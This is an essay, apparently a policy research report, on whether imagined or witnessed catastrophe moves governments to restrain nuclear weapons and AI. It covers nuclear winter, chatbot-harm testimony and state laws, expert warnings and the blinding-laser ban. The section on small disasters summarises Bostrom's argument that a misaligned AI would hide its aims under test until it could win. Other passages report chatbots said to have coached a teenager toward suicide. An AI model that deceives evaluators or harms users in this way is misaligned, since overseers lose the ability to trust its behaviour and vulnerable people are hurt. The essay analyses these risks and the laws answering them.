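The German philosopher Günther Anders heard about Hiroshima on the radio and was too stunned to write about it until the early 1950s, according to his 1982 introduction, quoted by Aphelis. He came to think that everyone shared his difficulty. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he argued that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. They could repent of killing one man and perhaps picture the deaths of ten, but "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever". The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his name for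 people in this position, "inverted Utopians", in contrast to ordinary utopians, who imagine a world they cannot build.

This resembles psychic numbing, which psychologists later measured, but Anders went further. He claimed that the size of an atrocity makes it easier to commit, because nobody can picture the result clearly enough to hold back. He also thought extinction would be worse than a very large number of deaths. In his 1956 essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*, he wrote that if humanity died "leaving no memory in any being", everything people had ever done would be as though it had never happened.

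As a remedy, Anders told readers to have "the courage to be afraid" and to practise stretching their imaginations until their feelings matched what they were capable of doing. He admitted that this might be impossible but thought people had to try. The later evidence is not encouraging, since the children who visited Hiroshima's museum lost their extra fear within a month. Anders drew on real events as well as imagination. He visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki, exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima raid, and cited the Japanese fishermen contaminated in 1954 as proof that bomb tests were more than experiments.

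Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, made fear a formal part of ethics in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Ferguson (2025) explains his argument in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*. Fear protects people well enough from dangers that may hit them soon, but it doesn't arise by itself over harm to distant generations. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to seek it out "by an effort of reason and imagination", so that an imagined evil can take the place of an experienced one. He called this the "heuristics of fear", using "heuristic" in its old sense of a way to discover something, because people learn what they value by picturing its loss. Nobody can feel afraid on command, so Ferguson interprets the duty as deliberate, emotional reflection.

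Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about the slow ruin of the environment. He reasoned that somebody has to choose to start a nuclear war, whereas industrial societies could exhaust the planet by carrying on as they were. His book influenced the German Greens and became a common reference in parliamentary debates, so an argument from imagined harm can reach politicians, although by then Germans could also see polluted rivers for themselves.

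People can use Jonas's method to support almost any policy by imagining an evil that the policy would prevent. The United States began building the atomic bomb, the weapon Anders wanted people to fear, largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. Germany never came close. Jonas called fear only a "first word", so somebody still has to work out which of the feared events are likely and whether the proposed response would make them less likely.

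The American journalist Jonathan Schell brought the subject to a much larger audience with *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which first appeared in *The New Yorker*. He noted that prisoners in Nazi and Soviet camps had struggled to survive partly so that they could bear witness. They expected somebody to judge what had happened to them, but extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Schell also separated the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of everyone who would have come later. If people stopped having children, nobody's life would be a day shorter, yet the species would die out. He worried that the thought of billions of deaths would hide this second loss. Testimony can't reveal it, because those future people would never exist to give it.

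Schell's most ambitious argument was that we should treat a possible extinction as though it were certain, because the chance might be small but the stake was infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". This proves too much, because if every chance of extinction counts the same, there is no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to a risk of one in ten. It would also forbid disarmament if there were any chance of its leading to a worse war. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin also denied that Schell had shown a significant chance of extinction.

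According to The New Republic, Schell believed that readers who stopped at the picture of a ruined country were as likely to fall into apathy as to act. His book may also have reached Soviet leaders. Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell as A Historian* repeats a story that the Soviet Central Committee had the book translated and printed in 100 numbered, top-secret copies. The story came from two men who said they had read the book in a dacha outside Moscow.

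### Nuclear winter

The year after Schell's book came out, scientists proposed that a nuclear war might threaten everyone, including people far from any explosion, by causing a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and cool the ground. Nobody has ever seen a nuclear winter, so the episode is a test of whether a calculation can build restraint as survivor testimony does.

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from a Mars mission. Powell describes how the astronomer Carl Sagan worked on Mariner 9, which reached Mars in 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm and found the surface much colder than usual. Sagan wondered whether the same thing could happen on Earth. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cut the sunlight reaching the ground at noon by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 percent.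 Sagan and four colleagues then estimated the effect on temperature. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few percent of normal and surface temperatures dropped to −25°C.

On 30 October 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*, Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with 80 million readers. A public relations firm promoted a conference held the next day, recruited artists to paint the frozen planet and set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists. *Parade* offered to deliver readers' letters to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out that this was a small action compared with the danger Sagan had described.

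Later work kept changing the forecast. The first calculations treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat that winds carry in from the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model, found a much milder and shorter cooling, and thought global extinction was extremely unlikely. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that the sun would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years. In their largest case, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos argued that fires after a small war between India and Pakistan would send up far too little soot to seriously damage the climate. Scientists still disagree, mainly about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

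Reagan took nuclear winter seriously. In a February 1985 newspaper interview, he said that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it. He compared the effects with those of a 19th-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in summer. But the next month his Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter, though uncertain, strengthened the case for deterrence and for his planned missile shield. The administration had used the film *The Day After* in much the same way.

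Mikhail Gorbachev gave the models more credit. In a 2000 interview, he said the Soviet and American calculations had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was looking back more than a decade later, and he had other reasons to cut the arsenal, including a failing economy. He also said the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had helped him imagine what a nuclear explosion would do. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide peaked at about that time and then fell steeply, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the models and how much to Chernobyl or the end of the Cold War.

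This model reached leaders within two years, but a model is much easier to dispute than a survivor. Anyone who disliked Sagan's conclusions could point to the 1986 revisions, but no later research could change how badly Sumiteru Taniguchi was burned.

### Small disasters as samples of large ones

Hiroshima was not an extinction either, but people who read about one burned city could picture a hundred. In 1953, when only two cities had suffered a nuclear attack, Eisenhower's European allies were already afraid of losing their whole civilisation. Perhaps we don't need witnesses to the worst case if we have witnesses to a smaller version of it.

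This works well for blast. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would therefore flatten buildings up to about ten times as far away, over about a hundred times the area. People under it would suffer many of the injuries that survivors have described.

Hiroshima was a poor guide to other effects of nuclear weapons. Its survivors had no reason to expect strontium-90 in milk on the other side of the world, or crops failing under a dark sky, because one fairly small bomb could not cause either. Similarly, the planners of the Bravo test were wrong to judge its fallout by an earlier explosion.

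A small disaster can also make a large one look more likely than it is. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might ruin harvests in Asia. The smoke darkened the sky near the Persian Gulf but stayed too low to spread far, and the harvests were safe. Sagan later acknowledged his mistake. The fires did not disprove nuclear winter, since smoke from a burning city might rise higher than smoke from an oil well.

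A small disaster is a fair guide to a large one if the same process causes the harm at both sizes and no new process starts in between. Some AI dangers probably meet this test. If somebody used AI to design a disease that killed a thousand people, it would be fairly easy to see how a more contagious one could kill millions.

It is much less clear whether the test holds for loss of control. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with aims its makers did not share would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak and to act against them only once it could win. If so, such a system, unlike a bomb, would have a reason to behave differently in a test. Good behaviour in a weak system would then be no evidence about a strong one, and the small disasters might never happen.

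Others expect warnings, because systems would differ and many would probably try something harmful before they could succeed or hide it. Both sides can accept Bostrom's reasoning about motives and still disagree about whether systems would learn to hide a bad aim before they could achieve it.

Developers also correct the failures they see. A correction may remove the cause and reduce the danger, or it may only teach the system to avoid getting caught. Either way, the small failures disappear from view, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the danger remains.

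## What has stood in for catastrophe in the AI debate

Nobody can yet describe an AI catastrophe from experience, so people who want restraint use other material. They tell the stories of people AI has already harmed, collect warnings from experts, write scenarios, make films, and stage demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The victims' stories have led to the most laws, though few of those laws would do anything about a catastrophe.

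### Parents and chatbots

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a US Senate subcommittee what chatbots had done to their children. *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls it the first major hearing on the subject. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Raine said that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching him towards suicide". Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer had died at 14 after becoming attached to a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a continuing relationship. The third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had harmed himself and survived.

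These parents' influence is easier to trace than that of the hibakusha. Garcia also testified to state lawmakers in California and, as Courthouse News reported, in Georgia, and both states later passed chatbot laws. When OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, asked state senator Lisa Reynolds what had prompted her bill, she named Adam Raine's story, which is a more direct link between a victim and a decision than any in the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings. She had read the story in the newspaper and, as a paediatrician, had heard similar things from patients.

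Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The main laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) are these:

| Law | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Signed May 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them |
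| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to a machine |
| Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Hawaii's in force, the rest from 2027 | Broadly similar to California's |
| California's second chatbot law | Signed September 2026 | Requires developers to assess risks to children and pass an independent audit |
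| New York's second chatbot law | In force from January 2027 | Bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour with children |
| EU ban on nudification apps | In force since 2 December 2026 | Bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent |

The parents' testimony only partly explains the chatbot laws. New York passed its first in May 2025, four months before the Senate hearing, though newspapers had already covered Sewell Setzer's death. States had also spent years writing laws to protect children on social media, so legislators had a model to copy. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that every new technology triggers this reflex to protect children and warns against a "moral panic". On that view, the testimony sped up laws that legislators were already inclined to pass.

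Companies also influenced what the laws said. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write the rules to exempt some key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found bills in six states that closely resembled Oregon's law but added exceptions protecting AI companies from some lawsuits. Google had intervened on at least three of those bills.

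Cynthia Montoya told Colorado legislators about her 13-year-old daughter Juliana, who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids* reports that parents thought the state's chatbot bill was too weak. The bill passed its last vote in one chamber by 24 to 11 despite Montoya's opposition, according to *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight. Her testimony may have helped to get a law passed, though it wasn't the one she wanted.

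### A ban and a delay in one European law

In July 2026 the European Union banned the use of AI to make intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and in the same law postponed its rules on many other uses of AI. The ban came out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a tool for editing images, and within days people were using it to digitally undress real women and girls in photographs. Estimates of the number of images vary enormously. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) gives a research group's figure of at least 6,700 in two days of January, while Eunews (2026) gives a campaign group's total of 3 million.

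The EU was then amending its AI Act of 2024, mainly to simplify it, and nobody had planned to include deepfakes. In March the European Commission confirmed that existing law did not ban systems capable of making such images. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package unless it banned them. Political groups in the European Parliament had at first disagreed about an explicit ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The Parliament passed the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

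The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also delays the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

An explanation based on identifiable victims fits much of this. The passages on deepfakes describe sexual violence against women and the loss of their dignity, while those on high-risk systems discuss late technical standards and compliance costs. Yet the postponed duties would also protect people AI is harming now. Someone rejected for a job by a biased program usually never learns why, so she cannot testify about it. She is as hard to identify as the Americans who died of cancers caused by fallout.

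The rival explanation is that the ban would cost companies little. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, a member of the Parliament who worked on the law, as saying that the cost to most providers "will be minimal" because they already block such images. The regulation still lets companies develop the technical ability to make them. It covers systems intended for that purpose and systems that predictably produce such images without reasonable safeguards. The high-risk duties, by contrast, would impose costs on a great many companies. The standards those companies were supposed to follow were also late, so officials would have had a reason to delay the duties even if the harm to rejected job applicants had been widely televised.

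Cost does not explain the timing, however. The ban would have cost about as little in 2024, when legislators wrote the AI Act and nudification apps already existed. The Grok scandal is the obvious reason they acted in 2026. Some of them could also imagine themselves as victims. Fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had circulated shortly before the vote, and ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted but AI omnibus falls short on simplification* quotes the Belgian member Assita Kanko warning that politicians could be targets. Legislators' fear for themselves and their families may have mattered here, as such fear did in the campaign against fallout.

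Kanko also thought the extended deadlines were better than nothing, especially combined with the ban, so the ban may have made the delay easier to vote for. The ban was also weaker in practice than it sounded, since only eight of the EU's 27 countries had named an authority to enforce it when the Parliament voted.

### Four Californian bills

Four AI bills that California Governor Gavin Newsom decided on in 2024 and 2025 offer another way to separate the influence of victims from that of cost. Two were about children and chatbots, and two were about future catastrophes.

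| | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots | SB 243 (2025): reminders and procedures for suicidal users | AB 1064 (2025): no companion chatbots for children if the chatbot could foreseeably harm them |
| Future catastrophes | SB 53 (2025): large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | SB 1047 (2024): safety precautions, a means of shutting models down, and liability for catastrophic harm |

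In both rows, Newsom signed the bill that required less of companies. He acted on the two chatbot bills on the same day, and the same bereaved families supported the general cause. Four decisions by one governor can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the cost to companies limits what victims can achieve, and that rules on catastrophe can pass without any victims if they cost companies little.

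Legislators seem to have become willing to place heavier burdens on companies as more cases became public. The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires independent audits, which are much more demanding than a reminder every three hours. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's new law could force a company to shut down its chatbot and destroy data.

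Congress has been much less responsive. Before a committee session in April 2026, the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for tough protections (Axios, *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, 2026). One bill before the senators, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. Levy found Congress still doing little about AI in late October. Another bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Its victims were recognisable and it would cost most companies little, but progress was still slow. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate in January 2026 but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, despite campaigning by the celebrity Paris Hilton.

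Congress has also not passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. But since August 2025 the EU has required the makers of such models to assess risks including loss of control, and the July amendment did not postpone that duty. This requirement doesn't fit a simple rule that politicians act only for people they can see. Victims seem to explain the timing of legislation better than how far it goes.

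### What experts have achieved by warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

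Britain responded within ten days by announcing an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. This is the best evidence that warnings can make governments take a danger seriously before it causes a disaster.

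But they agreed only to hold meetings, run tests and accept voluntary promises. An open letter in March 2023 had asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did. In September 2025 a group of scientists and politicians called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. The next month another statement called for a ban on building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. By early December 2026 governments had adopted neither proposal.

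The public supported the 2023 statement but did not seem to find the danger vivid. In a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities a few days later, 59 percent of Americans supported it and 26 percent did not. Only 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent chose nuclear war.

Experts are also less convincing witnesses than survivors. Some of those who signed ran companies that kept building the technology, which led critics to suspect them of advertising its power. Experts also disagree, so journalists can easily find one who does not warn of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But in the survey's open comments, one respondent said the biggest danger was that people would rule catastrophe out,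 and another said that current methods would not lead to general AI at all.

More discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreement about AI risk. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which people worried about AI argued with sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

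Experts who worry about AI also differ over which risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so there was some agreement but no consensus. The long list exaggerates the division, since several of the risks could lead to the same catastrophe. Still, the experts lack a single shared target, which hibakusha who wanted abolition had in nuclear weapons.

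The early history of the bomb gives little reason to expect expert warnings to produce restraint. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Katja Grace, studies the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Grace found his success limited or ambiguous at best. Szilard had more influence when he helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, and that warning encouraged the United States to start work on its own.

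### Scenarios, books and films

Fiction can supply details that a one-sentence statement leaves out. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, shows swarms of palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. In one scene, the drones attack students at a university. Campaigners showed the film at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that November. Millions of people watched it online, but diplomats still have not agreed on a treaty.

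The details also gave critics something to attack. The military analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such weapons and that nobody would find a defence against them. A survivor does not need to show that what happened to her is plausible.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes the next few years almost month by month. Companies use AI to speed up AI research and compete with China, and in one of two endings they lose control of a system that kills nearly everyone. In an interview that May, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Asked about pausing AI development, he worried that China would not pause too, and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Ronald Reagan had reacted similarly to *The Day After*.

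In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that includes a fictional account of an AI wiping out humanity. The documentary *The AI Doc* brought similar arguments to cinemas in 2026. We can't tell from sales figures whether either work changed anyone's mind, because many buyers were probably worried already.

Two films seem to have influenced presidents. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Forty years after Reagan saw *WarGames*, Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI. His deputy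 chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden more to worry about. That October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

Officials were already preparing Biden's order, so the film at most made him keener to issue it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. *WarGames* led to a more lasting policy, perhaps because a general could check the danger within a week and tell Reagan that it was real. Hans Jonas wanted imagined evils to take the place of experienced ones, but Reagan soon had the general's confirmation, whereas nobody can yet check whether a superintelligent system would turn on its makers.

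### Experiments on stories about AI

Many researchers who study AI's present harms suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about harms such as bias, and others about AI's benefits.

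The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. People in all the groups were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi measured these worries soon after people read the headlines, so the results do not show how long the extra worry lasted.

The experiments tested what individuals worry about, but critics are often more concerned about governments and funders. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave out documented harms. Ministers have limited staff and legislatures have limited time, so attention could be scarce for them even if it isn't for people reading headlines.

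*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises doubts about parts of this argument too. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and so distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success increased both the investment and the fear. Legislation also gives the distraction argument little support, because California passed laws on chatbots and on catastrophic AI risks within a few weeks of each other in 2025.

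In an experiment reported in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films mainly affected those who had seen many of them. A few minutes of fiction may therefore have little effect on people without years of earlier viewing. In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when people read that the weapons would protect American troops. Press, Sagan and Valentino had found that Americans' aversion to nuclear weapons could weaken in a similar way.

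### Whether concern for present victims carries over

People who think present victims can build a broader norm have a good precedent in the Lucky Dragon, whose crew's injuries set off a movement against nuclear war itself. Another precedent is drug regulation. In the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to reform American drug law had stalled when news broke that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. In October 1962, Congress passed a stronger version that required companies to prove new drugs worked, even though the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The victims helped to pass a reform that went well beyond their own injuries, because someone had already drafted it.

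There are signs that something similar could happen with AI. After the Senate hearing, IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* observed growing common ground between campaigners for children's safety and people working on AI safety more generally. All the witnesses had asked for some form of safety testing, which could also uncover other dangers. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that lawsuits over chatbots could increase pressure for federal safety standards. One lawsuit connects a single family's bereavement with harm on a larger scale. A father has sued Google, claiming that its chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life.

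*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms and catastrophic risk are linked causally as well as politically, because AI's current effects on society could make other catastrophes more likely. If so, some measures against present harms would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody intended them to.

The chatbot laws are narrow, dealing with sexual content, emotional manipulation and self-harm. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most of them exempt research applications, tools for software developers and systems that companies use internally. People who fear losing control of AI worry especially about systems like these, since a company would probably use its most capable model for its own research before selling it. Measures such as reminding users every three hours that they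 are talking to a machine would not reduce that risk.

Success could also reduce the pressure for further action, as it may have done after the test ban of 1963. Sam Hiner, who campaigns for stronger chatbot laws, told Transformer that legislators who passed the weaker bills would "feel like they did their job". He was talking about protecting children, but the same could happen with AI regulation as a whole.

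Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction reduce concern for present harms, so their result does not settle whether concern about present harms carries over to catastrophe. To test that, researchers could show some people testimony like Matthew Raine's and others a description of a different problem, then ask both groups some months later about measures against catastrophe, such as limits on training the most powerful models. The campaign against fallout suggests that some concern would carry over, but perhaps not far beyond the danger that first alarmed people.

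### Waiting for a disaster

Some people think that only a disaster will persuade governments to accept serious limits on AI. Their best evidence is that the alternatives, such as scenarios and statements, have produced little restraint that requires sacrifice. The laws passed on catastrophic AI risk mostly require companies to publish plans, assess dangers and report incidents. No government has made a leading company stop developing a more powerful model because of a scenario or a statement.

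Nuclear history partly supports them. Hatz describes work by Zaidi and Dafoe on 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this openness to the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of international crisis.

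But the plan failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of weapons. A disaster can make governments willing to discuss radical limits, but it does not make them trust each other. Waiting for an AI disaster is also a poor strategy if we might not recover from the first one, or if it might teach people to guard against the wrong danger.

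### One weapon and a general technology

The most basic objection to learning from the nuclear taboo is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. People use it to write software, diagnose disease and run companies. The taboo forbids one act, the use of a nuclear weapon, and everyone will know if somebody commits it. "Using AI" doesn't refer to any single act in this way, and most people who use AI don't want to stop.

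Hatz lists further differences. AI is software, which is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and AI changes faster than treaties do. Several works in the review add that there is no agreement about AI's risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

The last of these differences is smaller than it sounds. Most Americans approved of the bombing in 1945. People agreed early on that the bomb was important and frightening, but they took much longer to agree that nobody should use it. The current lack of agreement about AI therefore does not show that a norm can't form.

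Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that it gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rival powers, helps them see which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange. These benefits don't require AI to closely resemble a bomb. But a taboo needs something definite to forbid, so the objection has more force when the analogy is used to argue for one.

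The European ban shows that legislators can forbid a particular use of a technology without forbidding the technology. Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the rule is about "the way you use the systems, not the technology itself". The chemical weapons ban similarly allows chlorine in water treatment but forbids it on the battlefield. Rules like these suit dangers that come from what people do with AI, such as using it to design a disease.

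Taboos on using a technology are less suited to preventing loss of control, because the danger may come from building the system at all. A limit on how capable a model may be would have to cover the technology itself, and a breach, unlike a nuclear explosion, would not be visible outside the company. A taboo is more likely to form around acts that people can name and recognise, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

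## Rules agreed before anyone is harmed: blinding lasers and AI in nuclear launch decisions

No AI system has launched a nuclear weapon, but most nuclear-armed governments have already said that humans will keep the decision to launch one. A rule against something that has not yet hurt anyone is a pre-emptive norm. Campaigners who want more such rules usually cite a 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people.

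### The ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and a few were developing lasers that could burn a soldier's retina. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a Red Cross lawyer involved in the negotiations, traces the ban to 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few governments wanted the weapons, most of the others thought they were science fiction, and the proposal failed.

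The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts. One meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Senator David Reed had made a similar argument in defense of gas weapons in the 1920s. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it should limit the harm soldiers do to each other in battle.

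In September 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* calls the campaign's use of such photographs particularly effective. Nobody had a picture of a laser victim, so the Red Cross showed victims of an older weapon that caused a similar injury. The World Blind Union and an association of blinded veterans, whose members knew what it was like to lose their sight, also backed the ban.

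Still, in January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose having a treaty on the subject. Two new products then made the danger seem much closer. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, claiming in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its main purpose was to jam enemy sights, but it could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away.

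Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently and would support a treaty. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

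The motives included self-interest as well as compassion. The Red Cross warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts thought rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. The photographs made the injury easy to picture, and soldiers could imagine suffering it themselves.

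A conference in Vienna adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if the weapons have other purposes. The United States cancelled its rifle laser during the conference, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. But armies kept their laser range-finders and the lasers they use against optical equipment, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause incidentally. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four others objected, partly because a production ban would need inspections, and the conference left it out.

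### Whether the laser ban has held

The ban on use has probably held. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no member had violated the protocol and that no state had used such a weapon in war. In 2018 the Pentagon accused China of shining lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes, which China denied. The alleged injuries were far from permanent blindness.

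Human Rights Watch also claimed that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers, which is more doubtful. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, quoted China's official military newspaper as saying that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons" in recent years. The Chinese paper said the weapons could also damage night-vision equipment. An American official suspected a violation, but the protocol does not forbid making such weapons.

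Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them in battle, although Doswald-Beck describes the protocol on blinding lasers as the first such ban since 1868. In 1915 Germany released gas at Ypres from cylinders, which the 1899 ban did not cover. Governments gave up little when they agreed to either ban, but gas later looked valuable to armies stuck in trenches, while blinding lasers never became very useful.

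Crootof explains the success of the laser ban in much the same way. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, the ban was narrow, and armies could instead use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A soldier may still use a laser to kill an enemy but not to blind him, which Crootof calls "morally bizarre". Crootof argues against using the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which are hard to define and which armies value much more than blinding lasers.

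### What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

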